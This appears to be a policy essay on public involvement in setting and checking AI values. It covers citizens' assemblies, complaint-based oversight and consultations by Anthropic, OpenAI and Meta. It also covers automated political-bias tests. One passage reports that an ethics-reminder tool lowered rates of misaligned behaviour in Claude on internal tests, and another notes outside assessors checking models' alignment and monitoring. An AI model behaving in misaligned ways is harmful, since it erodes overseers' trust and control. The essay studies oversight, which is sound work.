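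Scotland provides some evidence that officials felt this discomfort. A political scientist who had helped guide the assembly told Einhauser that it was hard for a ministry to accept scrutiny from a new institution that had not been its idea. A former member of the secretariat worried that having civil servants keep pressing for the recommendations would amount to "funding a bunch of activists to knack the government". Einhauser also found that the government's response presented existing plans as progress and seldom rejected a proposal outright, though the thesis leaves open whether this was deliberate.

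A large study of local participation in Spain (Font and colleagues, 2018, cited by Einhauser) found that authorities were more likely to adopt proposals that cost less and challenged existing policy less. This helps explain why a sponsor might not welcome people who come back to ask about the proposals it dropped, but it doesn't show that sponsors end panels for that reason.

The Scottish Government's conduct only partly fits the theory. It funded the network that helped members hold it to account, which a government determined to escape scrutiny would hardly have done. But the grant terms described the members as "ambassadors for the process and their recommendations", a role better suited to promotion than inspection. The members themselves moved the network towards accountability. At their last planning event, they chose between two aims, setting aside local action to concentrate on holding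 the government to its response.

AI companies have fewer reasons to involve the public at any stage, since they don't answer to voters. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people for *Going public* between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of them at commercial AI labs. ChatGPT was released halfway through this period, so the interviews describe how labs worked just before AI became a mass product. The interviewees generally approved of public participation but described little of it. It took time and money that they struggled to justify, and it was often unclear who was responsible for it. One wanted to do more, but ranked it below other work such as making language models truthful. Others had to explain its value to colleagues in terms of revenue.

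One interviewee at a large company remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. A company that dislikes the result of a design workshop can hold another and may well get a different result. It would be harder to get a different result from a panel that had sampled a released model's answers and counted the one-sided ones, and a company that foresees this has a reason never to commission the count. Interviewees also said that labs had little incentive to publish what they did. Publishing their methods might give away intellectual property, and any publicity could help or harm the company's reputation. But monitoring doesn't hold a company accountable if nobody outside it can read the results.

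The same interviewee also observed, however, that five years of critical headlines about the technology industry had not affected share prices or revenue. If that is right, companies have little to lose from a lay panel's criticism and, perhaps more importantly, little to gain from its approval. The simplest explanation is that the labs in 2022 gave participation low priority, and would have given monitoring even less because no product decision depended on its results.

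This is an inference, because Groves and colleagues asked about participation in general and did not compare early input with monitoring. Most of their interviewees were already interested in the subject, so a typical lab may have done even less than they described. The newer survey by Kallina and colleagues points in the same direction, since so few of its respondents had involved the general public, but it was also about development. The incentive explanation will rest on sensible reasoning and scattered remarks until someone tests it directly by asking the same companies what they would pay for a panel before a release and for one afterwards, and why.

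### Monitors who cannot see what they are checking

A body may have a mandate, a budget and capable members but still be unable to find out what it is supposed to examine. New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force is the standard example. In 2017, city council member James Vacca proposed a law requiring agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. After objections, the council settled for a task force to recommend how the city should oversee such systems.

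The resulting law, Local Law 49 of 2018, gave the task force no power to make agencies disclose anything. It also exempted information that was proprietary or that might compromise public safety or interfere with police operations. In May 2018 Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the members, who were a mix of city officials, academics and advocates. Almost a year later two of the academics, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told a council hearing that the city had still not given the task force information about the systems city agencies used. They argued that general principles would be of little use unless members could test them on real cases.

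City officials had reasons for caution. Some systems belonged to private suppliers, and details of others might help people evade the law. "Automated decision system" was also hard to define, because a broad reading could include an ordinary spreadsheet. As a result, the task force had to advise on how to oversee systems that it could not list. Its final report, in November 2019, proposed a central structure for managing the city's algorithms but contained no inventory of them. The city did not require agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year until it passed a further law in 2022.

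The task force was not an example of lay oversight. It consisted mainly of specialists and officials, and its job was to design a system of oversight, not to monitor any particular algorithm. If anything, this strengthens the lesson. Professors with an official appointment could not get a list of the systems in use, and a panel of volunteers with no legal powers would be unlikely to do better. (Whether specialists should monitor alone is a separate question.)

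Snohomish County was more open. During the first weekend, members saw a list of AI tools that the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates and a program called Cora that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. The length of the list startled some members, and one wondered aloud why the assembly was meeting at all. But no county employee spoke to them. A spokeswoman said the county's executive branch kept its staff away to protect the independence of the process. Several members questioned this decision, and Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department.

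Keeping staff out of the room is reasonable when a panel of residents is deciding what it wants, because officials might steer them. But it would seriously hinder the panel if it later took on monitoring. A list shows that emergency operators have a program that suggests questions, but only the operators and their managers can explain how often they follow its suggestions or what they do when it is wrong.

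The company's panel would face a milder version of New York's problem. Anyone can question a public assistant and read its replies, whereas New Yorkers could not run the city's algorithms. But the panel would still need the company's help to get a fair sample of real conversations and the instructions the assistant was given. Privacy would be a legitimate reason for the company to withhold some of this material, but the company could also use it as an excuse.

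New York provides strong evidence that a lack of access can severely hamper oversight once somebody attempts it. It is harder to tell whether it also discourages people from trying, because a sponsor that expects trouble over access may decide not to set up a monitoring panel and leave no record of the reason.

### Members who drift away

Even a well-designed panel loses people, and at a rate that looks tolerable at any single meeting, it can lose most of its members before the model it monitors has been in use for long. Suppose a hypothetical panel starts with 100 members and loses 15% of its remaining members each quarter. It would have 52 members after one year and 27 after two. If it lost 5% a quarter instead, 66 would remain after two years.

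Scotland's Climate Assembly provides real figures, which Involve and Democratic Society recorded as they tried to keep the members together.

| Date | Activity | Members taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Around March 2021 | Survey at the end of the seventh weekend | 99% expressed interest in staying involved |
| By early September 2021 | Online questionnaire about what to do next | 35 of 101 |
| 6 September 2021 | Evening meeting to start the network | About 10 to 15 |
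| October 2021 to January 2022 | Three evening training sessions | Generally 8 to 12 at each |
| 4 to 6 February 2022 | Eighth weekend, on the government's response | 73 |
| 24 February 2022 | Evening meeting to plan next steps | 11 |
| After 24 February 2022 | Closing questionnaire | 8 |

The 99% figure is almost useless for predicting how many people will stay involved. People who have just spent seven weekends together will naturally say they would like to continue in some form, particularly before anyone has asked them to commit more time. Six months later, about a third answered a questionnaire and roughly one in eight came to a meeting. Of the 35 who answered, ten mentioned the time further involvement would take, and three wanted to know more about its purpose or likely effect.

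In February 2022, 73 members attended a full weekend, but less than three weeks later 11 came to an evening meeting. Most of the missing members had evidently not lost interest in the assembly for good. The weekend had a clear purpose, ministers to question and a secretariat to organise it, whereas the evening was for planning a volunteer group whose powers and funding were uncertain. This comparison can't separate the effects of those differences, and some members who would give up a weekend for the assembly may not have wanted to run a campaign. Still, it suggests that organisers have a good deal of control over attendance.

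A constant rate of loss is also too simple a model, since attendance rose from about a dozen to 73 and then fell again. If we treat the 73 who returned after 11 months as those left after a steady decline, about 92% stayed each quarter, and roughly half the panel would remain after two years. A forecast based on the evening meetings would be much lower for the same people. An organiser planning a monitoring panel should therefore ask how many members will come back for a specific task with an official audience. The Snohomish County figures don't help with these estimates. KNKX counts 29 members and the National Civic League counts 40, but neither explains the difference, so we can't treat it as a loss of members.

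Which members leave may matter more than how many. Suppose a panel has 50 people who trust AI and 50 who distrust it, and each quarter 80% of the trusting members stay, compared with 90% of the distrustful ones. After two years, about 8 trusting members and 22 distrustful ones remain. Dropout alone would have turned a panel chosen to resemble the public into one that mostly distrusts AI. The closing questionnaire in Scotland has the same weakness. Seven of the eight people who answered expected to stay in touch with other members, but the respondents were among the most committed people in the assembly.

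Organisers can replace those who leave. If 85% of members stay each quarter, keeping a panel at 100 means recruiting and training 15 people every three months, or 120 over two years. That is feasible for an institution with permanent staff, but much less so for a few volunteers who have just taken over a mailing list. In Scotland, the money and staff ran out first. Members there seem to have drifted away at least partly because the mandate had expired, so their leaving is weak evidence that ordinary people won't keep monitoring when given a proper role.

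### Complaints in place of inspection

A sponsor that closes its panel may still believe that the public is keeping watch, because anyone can complain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, explains the appeal of this arrangement. It was a response to critics who thought that the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise government agencies. The paper distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agencies' activities on its own initiative, to detect and deter violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, object to them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

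McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols spend time on conduct that troubles nobody, and they miss violations that voters care about because they only examine a sample. With alarms, other people do much of the work of detecting violations, and politicians can step in when a constituent has a grievance and take credit for fixing it. Apparent neglect was often a choice of the method that took Congress less effort, and McCubbins and Schwartz thought this method could also be more effective.

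The same reasoning appeals to anyone who runs an AI system with millions of users. A panel could read only a tiny fraction of the conversations, whereas users see all of their own. They will also report problems that no inspector would think to look for. A complaint channel costs the company little to set up and lets it say the public has a role after release.

Oversight that relies on complaints works only if users can see the problem. Suppose an assistant leaves out the opposing view in 4% of its answers when users lean one way on immigration, and in 8% when they lean the other way. Each person asks a question or two. Most get a balanced answer, and those who don't can't tell that the other side gets one more reliably. Nobody has grounds to complain of unequal treatment, because it shows only in the totals. An audit that put 1,000 questions from each side would find, on average, about 40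 one-sided answers in one set and 80 in the other, a gap too large to blame on chance.

Harms like this are common wherever a system makes many small decisions. A rejected job applicant sees only one rejection and can't tell whether a screening program turns down similar people more often than others. Some people don't know that a machine was involved. Others benefit from the error and have no reason to report it. Complaints also come disproportionately from people with the time, confidence and knowledge to make them, so a low number from a poor district may mean only that its residents don't expect a reply.

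The Snohomish assembly asked for both methods. Its members wanted county staff to disclose when they had used AI to answer a resident's email, and they wanted legal recourse for people whose data leaked. Both measures would help individuals raise an alarm. The proposed oversight board, with its audits and risk ratings, would be a patrol. The two can work together, because inspectors can use a cluster of complaints to decide where to look and can check whether those complaints are typical. The assembly itself came about partly through a similar sequence, in which reporters searched public records and a councillor read the results.

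Complaint channels miss harms visible only in totals, as a matter of arithmetic. The claim that they displace inspection is less certain. McCubbins and Schwartz explained why legislators would rely on complaints rather than inspection, but they were writing about Congress and federal agencies, not citizens' panels or software companies. To show displacement, a researcher would need cases in which a sponsor considered a standing panel and rejected it because a complaint channel already existed. In Scotland, by contrast, the mandate expired first, and the remaining members then planned to lobby politicians and speak to the press because nobody had given them an inspection role.

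## How public views enter AI models, and where the public's role ends

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each run a real counterpart to the hypothetical panel of a hundred people, asking a thousand or more members of the public how AI models should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published enough detail for outsiders to follow the process from recruiting participants to a trained model or a revised specification. In both cases, participants made their last decision before researchers settled the wording of the rules, and neither company reports going back to them with the finished text or the resulting model. Both companies rewrote their specifications in 2026, and the general public seems to have been less involved than in the earlier experiments.

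### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a language model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it was the first of its kind. The experiment adapted Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic already used to train Claude. In this method, developers write a list of principles, each an instruction for choosing between two possible responses, such as picking the more respectful one. A model makes many of these choices, and training then pushes it towards the kind of response it chose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written list more easily than the scattered judgements of crowdworkers that developers relied on before.

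A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not let the researchers balance the sample by race. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They doubted that the filter would distort the results much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. Going by that figure, though, a large minority might have failed the screening, and those people would soon be dealing with AI models too.

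Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They generally had to cast 30 votes before they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. They did not discuss the statements with one another.

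After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because changing the constitution could not give a chatbot any means of reporting. This technical objection was reasonable, but it meant participants could ask only for things the training method could supply.

The participants' involvement ended with voting. The researchers then chose among the statements by giving each one a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, then estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree with each statement. The score is the product of these two probabilities. If 88% of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.77, which was high enough for inclusion. If 98% of one group and 60% of the other agree,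 it scores 0.59, which was too low even though most people in both groups agreed with it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the outcome a kind of majority rule. This is a little harsh, because a statement could reach the cut-off of 0.723 only if at least about 72% of each group agreed with it. The criticism does apply to minorities too small or scattered to show up as a group.

The researchers chose the cut-off to match Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, partly because they expected training to work better with a list of similar length. They merged overlapping statements so that a popular idea would not count several times in training, and reworded the results as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several researchers did the merging independently, settled their differences by consensus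 and tried to change as little as possible. However, the published procedure has no step at which participants approved the final list.

Participants also did not decide which principle should take priority when two conflict. The researchers included each principle separately and, as they acknowledge, left the trade-offs to the model. The public therefore made only some of the decisions a model specification has to contain.

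About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized accessibility and impartiality more, and several of its principles resemble the hypothetical panel's rule about presenting both sides.

To see what difference this made, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on a broad test of knowledge and language (72.3% for the public's model, 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

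The results on politics were odder. One test compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans of different political leanings. The public's model matched every group two or three percentage points less well than the other model did. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. It was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real, whereas the other model refused to answer. Impartiality can mean either declining to take sides or setting out every side, and nobody went back to ask the participants which they meant.

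Instead, the researchers had paid raters from Surge AI, a data-labelling platform, compare the finished models. The raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The comparisons showed no significant difference in helpfulness. The model with Anthropic's constitution did slightly better on harmlessness, but the difference was barely significant. (The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text treats a higher score as better.) The raters were not selected to represent the public, and they judged helpfulness and harmlessness, not whether a response followed the principles that the 1,002 participants had voted for.

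Huang and colleagues point out that none of the tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. The closest evidence came from prompts that two of the researchers wrote to bring out differences between the models. The responses suggest that the constitutions had an effect, but they can't show how often the public's model broke a given principle. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle.

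The public's model was a research experiment, not a product. Its clearest link to a released model is one principle, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic chose this principle from the research and said in March 2024 that it had added it to the constitution for Claude 3.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which participants judged answers without proposing rules or reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then worked out from their judgements how its rules might need to change.

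OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had picked because the ideal answer was a matter of opinion. For every prompt, they ranked four answers and gave their reasons. They also scored criteria for judging the answers and added their own.

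OpenAI generated three of the four answers to reflect different opinions about how to respond, and took the fourth from GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT. Of the companies' schemes, this came closest to asking the public about a released model's behaviour. But OpenAI used the rankings to compare people's preferences with its written rules, and did not design the study to test whether GPT-4o followed those rules.

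For the comparison, OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model told to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

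The 80% figure measures how often the ranker agreed with people, not how many people approve of the Model Spec or how often OpenAI's models obey it. If it counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's mention of pairwise preferences suggests, a ranker that guessed at random would agree with people half the time. The ranker had also learned from data about human preferences in its earlier training, so some of the agreement may have little to do with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, as well as the more basic one that the Spec leaves a good deal open and another model might interpret it differently.

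OpenAI then tried two ways of finding changes to the Spec that would close the largest gaps. In the automated version, a reasoning model examined the disagreements, proposed edits, tested them by having the ranker apply the edited text, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other version, a researcher read what participants had written and proposed changes, and a reasoning model then judged whether the participants' explanations supported or contradicted each one. The researcher noticed things the automated process missed, such as that people would want the model to pay attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But relying on one researcher to read the responses would not scale to a much larger study.

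Both versions used a model's prediction of what participants would think instead of asking them. OpenAI concedes that certainty would have required "going back to ask humans directly about the proposed change" and its effects on model behavior. It did not ask participants about the final proposals, and lists this among the study's limitations.

OpenAI staff weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the rankings could not reveal. Some proposals only clarified the Spec's wording, because participants wanted what OpenAI had already intended. Others would have changed a principle, and OpenAI was less willing to change rules with greater authority. It adopted some proposals, deferred others to later work, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

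OpenAI quickly added the adopted changes to the Model Spec. Its notes on the 12 September 2025 version mention "several other improvements based on public input" in a list of otherwise technical clarifications. LLMBase's short news item *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated the guidance on political content, among other parts.

OpenAI had good reason not to treat the rankings as votes, because participants judged one conversation at a time. Someone might prefer a persuasive political message as the reply to a single request without approving of a service that could tailor such messages to millions of voters. OpenAI makes a similar point about erotica, which participants assessed without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. But this was also a reason to go back to participants, tell them about the wider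 risks and ask whether they had changed their minds, rather than have the company's experts consider those risks on their behalf.

The study counts as consultation on the IAP2 spectrum. The participants' role ended once they had ranked the sample answers, though OpenAI released the data so other researchers can check its reading of the rankings. Checking whether a model keeps to a rule requires seeing both the rule and how the model behaves. OpenAI's participants judged only the behaviour, and people in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment had chosen rules without seeing how a model would apply them.

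### Meta's Community Forums

Meta's Community Forums are closer to a citizens' assembly, because participants talk to each other before they give their final views. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Participants read briefing material, met online in small groups, put questions to experts, and answered the same survey before and after the discussions. This design can show how opinions change after participants hear the arguments, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's experiment could do.

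Majorities in each country accepted that a chatbot could seem human, or draw on a user's past conversations, as long as it told people so. Participants could easily check this a year later by opening a Meta chatbot and seeing whether it tells users what it remembers about them. But a forum of this kind ends with the second survey. Participants give opinions on principles, Meta decides what to do about them, and the method includes no later session to examine what the company has released.

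### Anthropic's constitution and conversations in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that explains how it wants Claude to behave and why. The company had come to believe that a model can use good judgement in unfamiliar situations only if it understands the reasons for its instructions. People who help write the constitution have a good deal of influence, because Anthropic treats it as the final authority on Claude's conduct and Claude uses it to produce and rank examples for training later models.

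*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists as authors five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and acknowledges external reviewers. The blogger Willison (2026) noticed that two of the 15 listed reviewers were Catholic clergymen, a priest with a master's degree in computer science and a bishop with a background in moral theology. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. For future versions of the document, it expects to consult specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Its account mentions no panel, vote or survey of the public, although Anthropic had run one of the best-known experiments in public input less than three years earlier.

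The change of format may be part of the explanation. In 2023, researchers could assemble a list of one-line principles from people's votes because each line stood on its own, but they could hardly compile a long argument about character and judgement that way. The public could still have been involved in other ways, such as through a panel that read a draft or compared Claude's answers with it.

Anthropic has put the constitution in the public domain, so anyone may read and reuse it. The company hopes a community of outside critics will develop. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggested that the document's importance would depend partly on which outsiders get a role in shaping it and putting it into practice. When it announced the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of advanced AI on society, Anthropic asked how society would help companies determine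 the appropriate values for AI systems.

Anthropic's interviews with about 81,000 Claude users reached far more people than any of the consultations. An AI interviewer asked how they used AI, what they hoped it would make possible and what worried them. Open questions on this scale can reveal concerns that researchers would not have thought to include in a survey. But Claude users who agree to an interview do not represent the whole public, since people who avoid AI are excluded. The interviewees also did not choose between possible rules or assess whether Claude's answers matched its constitution. Their answers could inform a later version of the constitution, and Anthropic would decide how.

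Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes a different kind of consultation, in which the company spent several months in dialogue with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains Claude to have, and the range of behaviours it chooses to evaluate. Influence over evaluation, which so far is only a hope, would bring them closer to a participatory audit.

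One conversation did lead to an experiment. Scholars working on neuroscience and character formation had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. When the company built the tool into Claude's decision process, rates of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, though it could not yet tell how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from pausing to call the tool. The scholars contributed the idea, and Anthropic designed the test and judged the outcome.

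Anthropic chose its guests for their knowledge of other fields rather than for technical expertise. They were lay people only in that narrow sense, and they were not meant to resemble the public. The company plans to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next. Civic institutions might bring in ordinary residents, but Anthropic does not promise in its post to give any such group a vote on Claude's values or a regular role in checking its behaviour.

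### OpenAI's revision of October 2026

OpenAI gives public feedback a more explicit place in its process. In its March 2026 account of how it writes the Model Spec, OpenAI attributes many changes to feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input, and says it is investing in collective alignment. Employees still make the decisions. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group from several departments gives final approval.

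The three revisions that followed OpenAI's September 2025 version dealt with topics such as mental health, teenagers and false premises. OpenAI mentions no new public consultation in its release notes for these revisions.

The revision of 29 October 2026 was much larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that the company's models increasingly face situations their instructions don't address, so they need to understand human intentions and values. The company reorganised the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It said it would keep improving the Spec as it learned from research, real-world use and feedback. Newsroom America's detailed summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), mentions no public vote or survey on these values. This suggests that OpenAI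 did not ask people about the new structure before adopting it, but the public may still have had some influence, because staff may well have drawn on the 2025 rankings when they rewrote the text.

People outside the company might have had views on some of the choices, such as whether a model should love humanity, which is hardly a technical question. OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style, letting the model adapt to each user's preferences. Mowshowitz objected that the cuts included two whole sections of the earlier Spec, "love humanity" and "be curious", that he did not regard as matters of style.

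The revision kept the default of objectivity, the rule closest to the hypothetical panel's concern. It also added that a model should not assume a user wants a particular perspective merely from a guess about what the user would like to hear. Participants in the 2025 study might be pleased with this, since they had largely agreed with the Spec on objectivity. They could compare the published versions to see whether the changes made after their study were also kept, but they would have no more standing than any other reader.

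### Who checks the released models

Both companies have recently given outsiders more access to their systems, but the outsiders are specialists. OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations that study or test AI models (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and procedures for handling disputes and publishing results. Anthropic is giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It also uses its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, to report gaps between the constitution and Claude's behaviour.

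The companies have shown that they can admit outside monitors on agreed terms. A lay panel would need several of the same terms, particularly access, a way to settle disputes and the freedom to publish. The companies have not announced a similar arrangement for the people they consulted about values, and other organisations run the evaluation projects that involve the public.

In the table, "none reported" means that the company has described no such step.

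| Scheme | Who took part | What they decided or judged | Who checked the result | Whether the company asked them again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Proposed principles and voted on them | Researchers and paid raters | None reported |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked sample answers and explained why | Reasoning models and OpenAI staff, who checked the proposed rules | No, not about the final proposals |
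| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 | About 1,500 people in four countries | Gave opinions on principles for chatbots | No check by participants reported | Only in the survey that closed the forum |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Outside experts and earlier Claude models | Commented on the text, while Anthropic decided | Anthropic, with access for METR | Anthropic expects to consult experts on later versions |
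| Anthropic's user interviews | About 81,000 Claude users | Described their uses, hopes and worries, but chose no rules | No rule to check | None reported |
| Anthropic's dialogues, reported May 2026 | Scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 groups | Offered ideas, but made no formal decision | Anthropic, through internal tests | Anthropic plans to continue the conversations |
| OpenAI's Model Spec revision, October 2026 | No consultation reported, beyond general feedback | Nothing reported | OpenAI, with four specialist organisations assessing its models | None reported |

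## Whether choosing values is enough without checking behaviour

The companies that asked the public about values ended the public's involvement before anyone checked a released model. They may have been right to leave the checking to people with technical skill, which works well when a check only requires counting. But many checks also require someone to decide what the public meant by a rule, and engineers have no special authority on that.

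### The case for leaving the checks to experts

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has long argued that citizens should choose a society's aims and leave the means to others. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *values only voting* (2017) quotes a 2008 statement of this idea and gives the usual reason for it, that citizens would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science to judge the means. Christiano (2019) points out in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* that a diverse society has no agreed way to identify experts on aims, so everyone should have an equal say over them. For practical knowledge, however, people depend on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they could not reproduce, and they mostly benefit from doing so. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) splits AI alignment in a similar way, into a normative problem of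 choosing a model's values and a technical problem of making the model follow them.

On this view, a panel lacks the expertise to audit a language model, much as a driver may not know how to test the brakes. Experts can also act faster, which matters because a company may have to withdraw a faulty update within days and a panel takes weeks to assemble. Real conversations also contain medical, financial and family secrets that users never agreed to show to a hundred strangers. Even *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), which argues for collective input at every stage of AI development, concedes that the details of model architecture are typically too specialised for the public to decide directly. It suggests that advocacy groups or regulators with the right expertise could represent the public instead.

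Automated tests can run on a scale no panel could match. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching the same topic from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. It agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

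In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions, written from five political perspectives, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. It then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias, a figure that a panel of volunteers would have no practical way to produce.

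However, Christiano attaches a condition to the division of labour. If citizens choose the aims but have no sense of whether society is pursuing them, their control is "highly incomplete". They need reasonable confidence that their choices are taking effect, partly so that they can rethink their aims once they see the results. They can rely on trustworthy signals from others for this confidence, as a driver relies on a garage's certificate, rather than inspecting everything themselves. The case for experts therefore depends on whether people can learn what they need to know from the experts' reports.

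### What the tests measure on political questions

The hypothetical panel wanted its assistant to present both sides, and two measures in Anthropic's test might show whether Claude does. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. But Opus acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses, and Sonnet in 35%.

Both results can be accurate. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of higher immigration and another asks for an essay against it. If the assistant writes two equally persuasive essays and neither mentions the other side, the pair is even-handed, but each user sees only one side. The panel might accept that, since each user asked for an argument, or it might want a sentence in each essay acknowledging that many people disagree. The company should report a figure near 95% in the first case and near 40% in the second, and technical skill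 can't determine which one the panel wants. Anthropic published both measures and acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

Agreement between automated graders doesn't show that their grades are right, because two graders can consistently apply the same wrong standard. Graders can also apply different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses as even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked.

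OpenAI's figure also needs care because it covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. OpenAI says the rate is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. If 1% of responses concerned contested politics and all the biased ones were among them, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political answers were biased. If only 0.1% of responses were political, the same overall rate would mean that 10% of political answers were biased.

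Ordinary people can supply information that these tests lack. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI responses on 20 divisive issues and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the more conservative side. When they told the same model to give each side a short paragraph, the averages were 0.69 and 0.68. In an earlier study, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all of 24 models leaned towards Democratic views.

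Approval still differs from compliance. One of Stray's participants objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the issue did not have two sides, although the answer would have fully followed the panel's rule. Both studies also relied on specialists to write the questions, draw the samples and analyse the ratings, so they provide more support for a mixed arrangement, in which experts gather the evidence and lay people judge it, than for a lay panel working alone.

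### Where the meaning of a rule can change

Many people work on the rule between the panel's vote and an answer on someone's phone. Experts can detect some of their mistakes, which are matters of fact, but nobody can identify others without deciding what the panel wanted.

Suppose 60 panellists want the assistant to present both sides, 25 want it to decline, and 15 want both sides presented unless one of them denies a group's basic rights. A summary of the votes that reads "the panel favoured presenting both sides" leaves out the exception. Whether a summary mentions every position is a factual question, but deciding whether the 15 held a separate view or a variation on the majority's takes judgement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI models often under-represent minority positions when they summarise public opinions. General-purpose models were also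 poor judges of the summaries. Their ratings never correlated with people's ratings above 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A small model trained on 3,600 human judgements did better, at about 0.48, so automation can help, but it needs human judgements to learn from.

Whoever drafts the rule has to define "contested" and "side", which mostly means working out what the panel meant. A longer rule does not remove the problem. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three leading models still disagreed about some conversations after receiving detailed written definitions. In most of the disagreements that the researchers examined, each model cited a different provision of the same document. A human could choose between them only by adding an assumption from outside the document about how suspicious to be of the user.

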